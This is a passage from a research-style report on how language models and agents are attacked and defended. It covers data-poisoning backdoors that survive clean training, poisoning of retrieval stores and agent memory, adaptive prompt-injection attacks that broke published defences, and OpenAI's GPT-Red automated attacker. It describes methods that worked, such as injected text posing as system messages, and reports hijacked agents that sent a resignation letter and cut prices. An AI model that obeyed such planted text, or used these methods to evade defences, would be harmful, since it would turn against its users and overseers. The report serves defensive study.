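Later training on clean data might remove a backdoor, but the evidence is mixed. In Souly's experiments, more pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been arranged. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, this raised the models' preference for the favoured brand by about 19 percentage points. After fine-tuning on clean data, 7.4 points of the shift remained in the smallest model (65 million parameters) and 2.6 in the largest (1.3 billion).

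Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that larger models kept more of a backdoor after further training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, to plant a backdoor that makes an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

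One version used a rare string as the trigger, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other used any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if it ran the attacker's command at least once. For the largest model, the file path worked on 92.7% of prompts and the rare string on 10.5%. For the smallest, the file path worked on 13.1% and the rare string on 2.1%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks.

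Counting any success in 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it may be. A backdoor that worked 8% of the time on every prompt would also reach about 93% on this measure. The measure still makes sense for an agent that many people use, because the attacker needs only one success. The attack also needed far more poison than Souly's, with a rate of 0.1% corresponding to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run.

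The form of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some were mock conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and ran the command. Others were ordinary-looking texts, such as notes on a software change, which stated that the command belonged with the trigger. With the file-path trigger, the mock conversations worked on only 3.2% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 92.7% for the plain statements. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites responses the model has learned to imitate, but not what it has learned as fact.

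A backdoor can also seem to disappear and then return. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough to make a model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Preference training on clean data brought that rate close to zero.

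The researchers then reversed 5% of the human comparisons used to train the reward model, so that it preferred harmful answers after the trigger. This had almost no effect on a model with clean fine-tuning. In the larger models with poisoned fine-tuning, it restored the backdoor, which suggests that clean training had suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. A company that tested each dataset separately could conclude that both were harmless. When the researchers added a round of clean preference training before using the reward model, the backdoor did not return.

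They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains on the comparisons without a reward model. When they poisoned 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the comparisons, the attack succeeded every time. This is weaker evidence that an old backdoor had returned, because poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons and none of the refusals still gave a 92.8% success rate.

Later training may mainly remove behaviour that it contradicts, which would explain some of these differences. Sanderson's backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, which preference training teaches it to refuse. Hu's clean data taught the agents to use a command line but probably never contradicted the planted claim about file paths. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an earlier pretraining study with similar results. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, attacks that produced gibberish,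 spread false beliefs or leaked prompts outlasted later training, while jailbreaks persisted less well.

This explanation does not cover every case. Graf's brand preferences faded with training on general chat and safety examples that were not written to correct them. The TrojAI report also describes backdoors that survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and even adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Developers therefore cannot assume that ordinary safety training will remove hidden behaviour from a poisoned model.

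### Retrieval stores and saved memory

An attacker who poisons a retrieval store does not have to change the model. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. Five can be enough because the software passes only the best matches to the model. However large the store is, the attacker's documents have to rank above the legitimate ones for that question.

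Each planted document must match the same question and support the same false answer, so the documents tend to resemble one another. *GuardRAG* (2026) examined 900 cases across three attacks and found that in 896 of them, the poisoned documents were on average closer in meaning to one another than to the honest documents. A defender can look for such clusters. An attacker who knows this can vary the wording, but the documents must still match the question.

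Another detector, in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), looks for the words in the retrieved documents that most influenced the answer. With five retrieved documents, it caught 88% of the poison and had a false alarm rate of 13%. With ten, it caught 99%, but the false alarm rate rose to 58% and each query took about ten seconds. If attacks are rare, nearly all the alarms will be false at either setting, and the people who check them may stop taking them seriously.

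A prompt injection can outlast the session in which it happened if the agent saves it to memory, as Greshake's test agent did. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a newer demonstration by the security company Forcepoint on a travel assistant that remembers preferences and booking instructions. The researchers made a web page that looked like emergency travel advice and contained hidden text naming a fake travel company. A separate program extracted the page's visible and hidden text and passed it to the assistant, which saved the fake company as a useful fact. When the user later asked for travel advice, the assistant recommended the fake company.

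By then, the page that supplied the false fact was no longer in the model's input. The user saw only a recommendation from an assistant that seemed to remember her preferences, possibly months after it had read the page. Forcepoint proposes giving each new memory a risk score, then rejecting or isolating the risky ones or asking the user about them. This might catch an instruction to ignore a security rule. A false phone number for a real supplier would be harder to catch, because nothing in the note shows that it is wrong. Recording where each note came from would let the user delete everything the agent had saved from a suspicious page.

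### Finding and removing poison

Provenance records show where each piece of data came from and let a developer check that it has not changed. The publisher of a dataset of web addresses can supply a hash for the file at each address, a short code computed from the file's contents. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash and discard the file if the two differ. After Carlini and colleagues warned of the risk, the maintainers of six of the datasets they had examined added hashes.

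Checking hashes stops the attack on lapsed domains, but it rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A matching hash also does not show that the file was harmless when the publisher first collected it.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest holding back each snapshot so that trusted editors' corrections can be added. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page and filtering them more strictly, because current filters score whole documents and a short comment hardly affects a document's score.

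Filtering is difficult when an attack needs so little poison. If 250 documents are enough, the attacker can plant 2,500 to get past a filter that catches 90% of them, or 25,000 to get past one that catches 99%. Planting more documents takes more work and is easier to notice, but the attack is still possible. The plain statements that worked best in Hu's experiments also look like ordinary technical writing. In fine-tuning data, poisoned answers written by a language model can be fluent enough to get past human reviewers, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026).

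*TraceGuard* (2026) starts from the fact that a few poisoned examples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, so the attacker cannot easily avoid giving them a common pattern. A filter can search for that pattern instead of judging each example separately. But such a filter can miss poisoned data if it examines the wrong collection. In Clarke's results, the 5,000 number lists had no effect on their own, so a developer who tested them separately would have approved them. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting the training data, which could remove odd strings and stock phrases but would probably do less against a false claim, because a faithful rewrite keeps the claim.

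A developer who suspects that a finished model has a backdoor can search for the trigger by trying many inputs and looking for a sudden change in behaviour. There are too many inputs to try them all, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{25}$ different strings of five tokens. The developer therefore needs signs that the search is getting closer, but there were few in Souly's fine-tuned models, which behaved normally when the trigger was slightly wrong. Hu's file-path trigger would be easier to find, since it worked on paths that never appeared in the poisoned documents. However, some backdoors are provably undetectable by any practical test.

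A user can also search a downloaded model for a backdoor before it has appeared. The survey of fine-tuning security lists attacks in which the backdoor appears only after a user fine-tunes a published model on their own data, so the user would have to search again after every round of training.

Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor if the developer has found and removed the poisoned data, but it is very expensive for a large model. Further training on clean data is cheaper but less certain to work, and the backdoor may only be dormant when a later test doesn't find it, as in Sanderson's experiments. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, because the backdoor can do damage only through a command, whatever its trigger.

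## Why published defences keep being broken

Researchers who propose a defence against prompt injections or jailbreaks often report that almost no attacks get past it. Other researchers then try harder and get past it most of the time. The same thing happened earlier with defences for image classifiers, where attacks are easier to define and the record goes back more than a decade.

### Changes too small to see

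An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to a category, such as "car" or "ostrich". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a change too small for people to notice could make a classifier give a wrong answer of the attacker's choice. Their paper gave adversarial examples their name. For a picture $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that satisfies

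$$f(x+r)=l \quad \text{and} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m,$$

where $f$ is the classifier and the second condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values within the valid range. They found a very small change of this kind for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. In one demonstration, a well-known network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

Random noise is much less effective than adversarial changes. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still recognised 51%. It recognised none of the adversarial versions, which were far less distorted. Some adversarial examples also fooled networks they were not made for, including networks trained on different pictures. Among six small networks, the share of examples made for one network that also fooled another ranged from about 2% to 87%, depending on the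 pair.

Most later attacks on classifiers follow the gradient. Starting from the original picture $x_0$, the attacker repeats the step

$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{normalize}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big).$$

Here $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, $y$ is the right label, and the gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the penalty grows fastest. The attacker moves the picture a distance $\alpha$ in that direction, and Proj moves it back if it is too far from the original. After hundreds or thousands of steps, the classifier usually gives a wrong answer. A defender can make this search fail without removing the adversarial examples, and many did so without realising it.

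### Ten, seven and thirteen broken defences

By 2017, attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had largely failed, so some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods from seven papers and evaded all of them. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use.

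Two of the methods trained a network to recognise adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, they caught about 98% of the examples made by an attacker who didn't know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner then treated the classifier and detector as a single network with one extra category, "adversarial", and searched for images that this network would put in the wrong ordinary category. The attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than before.

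A defence can look strong because the attack designed for it was weak. The best of the ten methods ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and rejected any picture whose label kept changing. It caught 60% of the pictures from Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. They then found that the formula guiding their search was badly scaled, replaced it with one that averaged over many random versions of the network, and fooled the defence 98% of the time. On colour photographs, the changes had to be about five times as large as without the defence, but they were still invisible.

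Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for leaving the attacker without a useful gradient to follow. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

Some of these defences passed the picture through a filter $g$, such as image compression, before the classifier $f$ saw it. The filter had no usable gradient. But it was designed to leave the picture nearly unchanged, so $g(x) \approx x$. The attackers ran the real filter and then calculated the gradient as if it had done nothing:

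$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The approximation is slightly wrong at each step, but good enough over many steps.

Other defences altered the picture at random, so that a gradient calculated for one random choice was useless for the next. One resized and padded each picture, and its designers dismissed an attack on a larger range of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of these random changes $t$, using the fact that

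$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla f(t(x))\big].$$

The designers' strongest attack had left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. This one reduced it to zero.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a test has gone wrong. An attacker who can see the gradient should do at least as well as one who cannot, and an attacker who may change the image without limit should always succeed. If either is not true, the search for an attack is probably getting stuck, and the good result is not evidence that the defence works.

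Testing then improved. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no defences had faced an adaptive attack in 2017, but a third had in 2018 and nearly all had by 2020. They still got past all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences, even though almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own defence. The successful attacks were simpler than the designers' and used only well-known tools.

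The usual explanation, that researchers tested their defences against attacks not designed to break them, fits 2017 well. By 2020 most designers were targeting their own defences but failing to find the weaknesses, which is harder to correct with a rule. Tramèr and colleagues found no single attack that would have worked on all thirteen defences, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Incentives probably play a part too, since a designer who breaks his own defence loses a publication.

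Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random. They aimed only to show that the original claims were too high, not to reduce accuracy to zero. Even so, most of the defences added no robustness to the models they were meant to protect.

### An attacker that learns from each attempt

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, several of whom had developed these earlier attacks, reported breaking 12 defences for language models. They think such defences are tested less well than image defences were ten years earlier.

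One reason is that language models are harder to attack automatically than image models. A short program finds adversarial pictures better than any person can, because it can change a pixel by a tiny amount and see whether that helped. Text has no equivalent of a tiny change, since the gradient may point to a value between two tokens, and the real token the attacker rounds it to may have a different effect. Automated attacks on text are therefore slow and unreliable, so researchers who test a defence tend to use lists of old attacks or run a general-purpose attack briefly.

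Nasr and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as a loop in which the attacker proposes texts, scores them by trying them on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates how it produces new ones. They ran this loop with four kinds of attacker.

The gradient attacker uses the gradient to choose which tokens to swap. Because it is unreliable, the researchers used it on only one defence. The reinforcement learning attacker is a language model without safety training. It writes a text, sees the reply and a score, and tries again for five rounds. After 32 sessions on a test case, training adjusts its parameters to favour what scored well. The search attacker keeps a pool of texts and uses one language model to improve on them and another to rate the results from 1 to 10. It makes up to 800 attempts at each test case. The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition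 with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's actions as it read their text.

The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded. Most of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks that comes with a standard injection text. In these tests, "fixed attack" means the standard text and "adaptive attack" means the search attacker. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the tests of MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model and acted as the agent. A dash marks defences tested on other benchmarks, where the standard text does not apply.

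| Type of defence | Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 30% | 100% |
| Emphasis | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Emphasis | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Emphasis | RPO | – | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | – | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | – | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% (designers' figure) | 96% |
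| Detector | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Detector | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Detector | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Detector | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | near zero (designers' figure) | over 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
| Secret check | MELON | 0% | 89% |

Most of the designers had originally reported success rates near zero. Some defences did little even against the standard text. Spotlighting reduced that text's success rate on Gemini only from 30% to 28%. Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for this kind of defence, but Spotlighting reached 1% only with MetaSecAlign. That model had been trained to resist injections, and the standard text succeeded against it just 5% of the time even without Spotlighting.

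An automated attacker can also score well without achieving anything. Against StruQ, the reinforcement learning attacker learned to repeat the target phrase many times, which raised its score because language models tend to echo repeated text. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### How each kind of defence fails

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both are based on the assumption that a planted instruction works by distracting the model from its task. Successful attacks instead presented the harmful action as a step that the user's task required, such as a check needed before the agent could continue. Reminding the model of the task doesn't help, because the extra step appears to be part of it. RPO, which targets jailbreaks, adds a prompt optimised automatically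 against known attacks. The attacks that beat these three defences were of the same types as those that worked without them.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on attacks produced by templates and automated searches. A model can learn to resist these attacks without learning what they have in common with attacks it has never seen. Most of the successful attacks on these defences imitated messages from the system around the model, which suggests that training had not taught the models to judge where a text came from.

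The four detectors are separate classifiers that look for planted instructions. Three are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and Google keeps the details of the fourth, Model Armor, private. The texts that got past them read like ordinary office notes, such as a policy that certain files must be deleted after a meeting has moved. A detector could flag such notes only by also flagging many real ones, which the detectors already did too often. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its users' tasks on AgentDojo with no defence, but only 39% with either PIGuard or Protect AI. PIGuard's 71% is the best result in the table, but using it cut the number of tasks the agent completed by nearly half. Nasr and colleagues say that combining several detectors did not solve the problem, though they think detectors are still worth having against unskilled attackers.

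The last two defences depend on a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel gives a model the suspicious text, tells it to ignore the text and asks it to repeat a secret key. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably taken control of it. The successful attack redefined the model's task rather than telling the model to abandon it. A model asked to judge whether a review was positive or negative instead sorted it as spam or not spam, but could still repeat the key when asked.

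MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from planted text rather than the user. On Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, the search attacker succeeded in 76% of test cases without knowing about the second run, because some texts happened to work only in the first run. After the researchers gave it a description of MELON, it wrote texts that asked for the harmful action only when the agent was doing the user's task, and its success rate rose to 95%. Kerckhoffs's principle predicts this result, since the defence relied on keeping its design secret rather than something easy to replace.

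### People, programs and the cost of an attack

The human attackers and the search attacker overlapped on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and sometimes a defence. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and only one had to succeed, whereas the search ran once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

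Attackers can succeed in every scenario even if few of their attempts work. In the competition's test of MELON, 11.1% of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on and no defence, but only 0.4% succeeded with MELON. That would stop many people who have only a few tries. In some other comparisons, attacks succeeded more often against the defended agent than the undefended one. With Spotlighting, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%, perhaps because participants put different amounts of effort into different challenges.

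A defence that fails against an attacker with unlimited computing power may still be good enough against real attackers, who have less. Nasr and colleagues tested against the stronger attacker because they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much computing power it takes to break them. Athalye and colleagues made a similar point about images. They do not consider one defence more robust than another because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

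A company that only wants to make attacks harder can learn more from the number of attempts they take. When the search attacker succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 13 to 46 attempts, depending on the defence, which an ordinary criminal could easily manage.

The attackers' main advantage was that they could see how the agent responded and, when attacking a detector, how confident it was that the text was an attack. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually sees neither, and repeated failures might attract attention. But three of the four detectors are not proprietary, so an attacker can practise on a private copy first.

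### What a fixed list can show

Testing against a fixed list of attacks can be misleading. AgentDojo's standard attack text never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search attacker succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of test cases. A company that relied only on the standard text would have wrongly concluded that the model needed no protection and that every defence was perfect.

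Designers who build a defence around a fixed list of attacks risk fitting it too closely to that list. In most of machine learning, a system with this fault still works to some extent on cases similar to those it was built for, but an attacker has good reason to avoid such cases. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. They also warn against treating the study's automated attacks as a target, because a defence could stop those attacks and still be insecure.

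GPT-5 Mini still did better than the other models under adaptive attack. The search succeeded in 47% of test cases with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that more parallel attempts would have raised these rates, but they did not test this. The drop from 75% to 47% seems inconsistent with their statement that prompting defences add no robustness. The drop may be due to chance, because they ran the search once per test case and found that results varied a great deal between runs.

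### Web agents attacked through pop-ups

Others have since found the same pattern. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) got past all eight prompt injection defences they tested, and Rahman and Alouani (2026) evaded detectors that check a model's internals for signs that it has drifted from its task. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies.

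Zhang and colleagues studied agents that browse the web by looking at screenshots. Some agents saw only the screenshot, while others also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. The researchers built mock versions of ten real websites and added pop-ups that looked like routine notices, such as a request to sign in again. Each pop-up's button led to a fake sign-in form, a permission request or a malicious file, but its destination appeared only in the page's code. An attack counted as successful if the agent typed into the form, granted the permission or requested the file before the defence intervened.

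In the adaptive version, a language model given information about how the defence worked rewrote the pop-up after each failure, with at most ten attempts per page. The researchers then ran the best page three more times. On average, the attack succeeded in 91.87% of these runs across ten defences for the screenshot-only agent, and in 91.99% across eleven defences for the other agent.

Adaptation mattered less than these averages suggest. The original pop-ups, written without any defence in mind, already succeeded in about 78% and 81% of runs on average. WARD, a detector trained to spot malicious web content, blocked every attack on an older benchmark whose pop-ups openly stated the harmful request. On the new pop-ups, which were politely worded, its larger version let through 91.5% of attacks on the screenshot-only agent, hardly fewer than the 92.0% that succeeded with no defence.

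Adapting the attacks made the most difference where a defence had seemed to work. SnapGuard, which examines screenshots, limited the original attacks on the screenshot-only agent to a 24.3% success rate, but the adapted attacks succeeded in 78.3% of runs. Nearly all of its early alarms had come from a measure of the page's visual complexity, which has little to do with whether a pop-up is malicious. DeAction, which checks whether each action fits the user's task, did best for the agent with the list of page elements, but adapted attacks still succeeded in 74.1% of runs. It also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

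The agent in these tests used a small open-weight model, and about nine in ten of the pop-ups worked on it when it had no defence, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest agents. The successful pages also worked on two other models, both fairly small, in more than 80% of runs with every defence.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained the larger WARD detector on their attack pages, and the attacks' success rate fell to zero for both agents. But the retrained detector also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one agent and 76.7% for the other. They compare the retrained detector with the original detector's results on the unadapted pages, and report no new search for pop-ups that would evade the retrained one. WARD's first perfect score did not hold when the wording changed, so this one should be treated with the same caution.

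### What has held up

Adaptive attacks broke all 12 defences in Nasr and colleagues' study, and every defence that Zhang and colleagues tested against such attacks. Nasr and colleagues left out designs that fix the agent's steps before it reads any outside text, because those designs made the attacker's goal impossible in most of the study's scenarios. Such designs suit a limited range of tasks.

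With images, one approach has lasted. Two of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018 kept the robustness their designers had claimed, and both used adversarial training. The stronger, by Madry and colleagues, chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^N} \ell(x+\delta;\, y;\, F_\theta)\Big].$$

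The inner part is an attack, which looks for the change $\delta$ that does the most damage to the current model $F_\theta$ without altering any of the $N$ pixel values by more than $\epsilon$. The outer part trains the model to reduce that damage. At each step, the developer attacks the current model and trains it on the result, so the attacks improve along with the model, whereas a list of attacks prepared in advance would soon be out of date.

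The training gave useful but modest protection. On a standard set of small colour photographs, the trained model classified 47% correctly under attack when each pixel value could change by about 3% of its range. An ordinary model classifies about 95% of the unaltered photographs correctly and almost none under such an attack. The training also protects mainly against the kind of change it used. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that the method scales poorly to larger models and tends to lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. Certified robustness usually does not cover even all the changes that are too small for people to notice.

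Adversarial training helps only if the attack used in training is strong. One defence broken in 2018 combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding pixels, and had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. Its designers had trained it against a weak attack. A stronger attack cut accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Tramèr and colleagues later found the same fault in other combined defences.

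Nasr and colleagues think this lesson applies to language models, and that only training against attacks optimised during the training itself has produced meaningful robustness. However, Data Sentinel's detector was trained against an opponent that was trying to beat it, and it still failed when an attacker redefined the task. With images, a limit on the size of the change allows a good search to cover most of what an attacker could do, but planted text has no such limit. Self-play training, in which an attacking model and a defending model improve together, can therefore protect a language model only against the kinds of attack that the attacking model finds.

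## Training models against automated attackers

Adversarial training gave image classifiers lasting protection because developers generated new attacks against the current model at every training step. AI companies now train agents similarly, using a second language model to write the attacks. The agents become much better at resisting that attacker, but it is less clear how well they resist others.

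### A minimax problem

Let $z$ be a task that a user gives an agent, such as summarising her email, and let $A(z)$ be all the texts that the threat model lets an attacker plant in what the agent reads. Let $L$ be a penalty for an agent with parameters $\theta$ that neglects the user's task or obeys the planted text $a$. The developer wants to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{a \in A(z)} L(\theta; z, a)\Big].$$

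Training a model against an automated attacker is a minimax problem, in which the developer minimises a penalty that the attacker maximises. Adversarial training of image classifiers has the same form, but the attacker's search is harder here because gradients work poorly on text and cannot pass through an agent's calls to its tools.

The developer can instead train an attacker model, with parameters $\phi$, to write the texts. If $\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid z)$ describes how likely it is to write each text for task $z$, the problem becomes

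$$\min_\theta \; \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid z)}\big[L(\theta; z, a)\big].$$

The average penalty from the attacker's texts cannot exceed the penalty from the worst possible text. A low average penalty may therefore mean that the agent is robust or that the attacker is weak, and the developer cannot tell which from training alone.

Unlike a fixed list of attacks, an attacker that learns during training can adapt as the agent improves. Once a trick stops working, it no longer earns the attacker a reward, so the attacker has to look for another.

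The developer also has to prevent the agent from avoiding attacks by doing nothing. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of $u(1-v)$, where $u$ is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and $v$ is 1 if it completes the attacker's. An agent that refuses to open any email scores zero, the same as one that obeys a planted instruction.

### The instruction hierarchy

To reward an agent for following the right instructions, a developer first needs a rule for which instructions are right. The instruction hierarchy provides one by ranking the sources of text in the model's input. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order, from highest to lowest, as system messages, messages from the application's developer, the user's messages, and the output of tools. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranking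 source.

Developers teach the hierarchy with conversations that contain such conflicts. For example, a system message might tell the model never to reveal a PIN, and an attacker might then write a user message that tries to extract it. A program checks the reply and rewards the attacker if the PIN appears, or the model if it doesn't. OpenAI, like NIST, calls this kind of attack a "direct prompt injection".

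Some conflicts have no clear right answer. In one example, a system message banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The checking program would count the Chinese characters as a violation, although a person might not. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploited such ambiguities, so some recorded successes reflect faults in the rules or the grading.

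The hierarchy also works only if the model recognises where a text came from. GPT-5.1 had learned the hierarchy but resisted only 5.2% of attacks that imitated its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues discovered this type of attack independently. When He and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that had also learned the hierarchy, an automated search hijacked it in 37 of 40 test cases.

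### From the Atlas browser to GPT-Red

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an automated attacker that targets the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, the company's web browser. Like one of Nasr and colleagues' attackers, it was a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It could send a draft attack to a simulator, which ran the browser agent on it and returned the agent's actions and private reasoning. This gave it an advantage over attackers built by outsiders, because OpenAI does not show them the agent's private reasoning.

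In one demonstration, the attacker planted instructions in an email. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it sent her chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent, focusing on attacks that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. The company gave no success rates, so outsiders could not tell how much the training had helped.

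OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) announced a much larger attacker, also called GPT-Red, in July 2026, and Wallace and colleagues published a preprint on it the same month. GPT-Red trains by self-play against a group of defender models doing ordinary tasks for users. For each task, the software chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak a secret key.

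GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at the chosen place. It writes a draft, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. When it submits a final version, programs and other language models check that it followed the rules, and it earns nothing if it broke them. The defender then continues its task with the planted text in its input. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the user's task. If the defender stops working, neither model earns a reward, so the two rewards are not exact opposites and the minimax formula describes the training only roughly.

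In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues had already observed in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that automated attackers tended to be varied or effective, but not both. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths. When they trained an attacker against nine models, the attacks it wrote for one did not always work on the others, which suggests that it had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

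GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI later trained GPT-5.6 against attacks written by the finished GPT-Red. It had already used earlier versions of the attacker to train several previous models.

### GPT-Red's results

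OpenAI tested GPT-Red on its own copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, which were not used in training. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Much of this lead may come from testing drafts. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts on the defender. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

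GPT-Red also attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It disguised its message as one from a trusted administrator.

How well GPT-5.6 resists attacks depends heavily on the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Wallace and colleagues report that when GPT-Red planted text in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attacks on GPT-5.6 worked. The 3.8% that The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives for "stronger" injections is probably the same result.

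Wallace and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.6's robustness would carry over to material kept out of its training. They held back the more successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each area of work, and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each test, but no more than 89%. At least 11% therefore appeared to succeed in each test, although grading errors may account for some of them.

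GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a fixed set that people wrote for the competition. This is weaker evidence than the tests in which GPT-Red could adapt, because the attacks in the set could not change in response to the model's defenses. OpenAI also says that the training did not reduce the model's ordinary capabilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

OpenAI produced all of these figures itself. It trained both the attacker and the defender, chose most of the tests, and keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals cannot use it. Outsiders who want to check the results have to build their own attacker.

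### Why direct training fails

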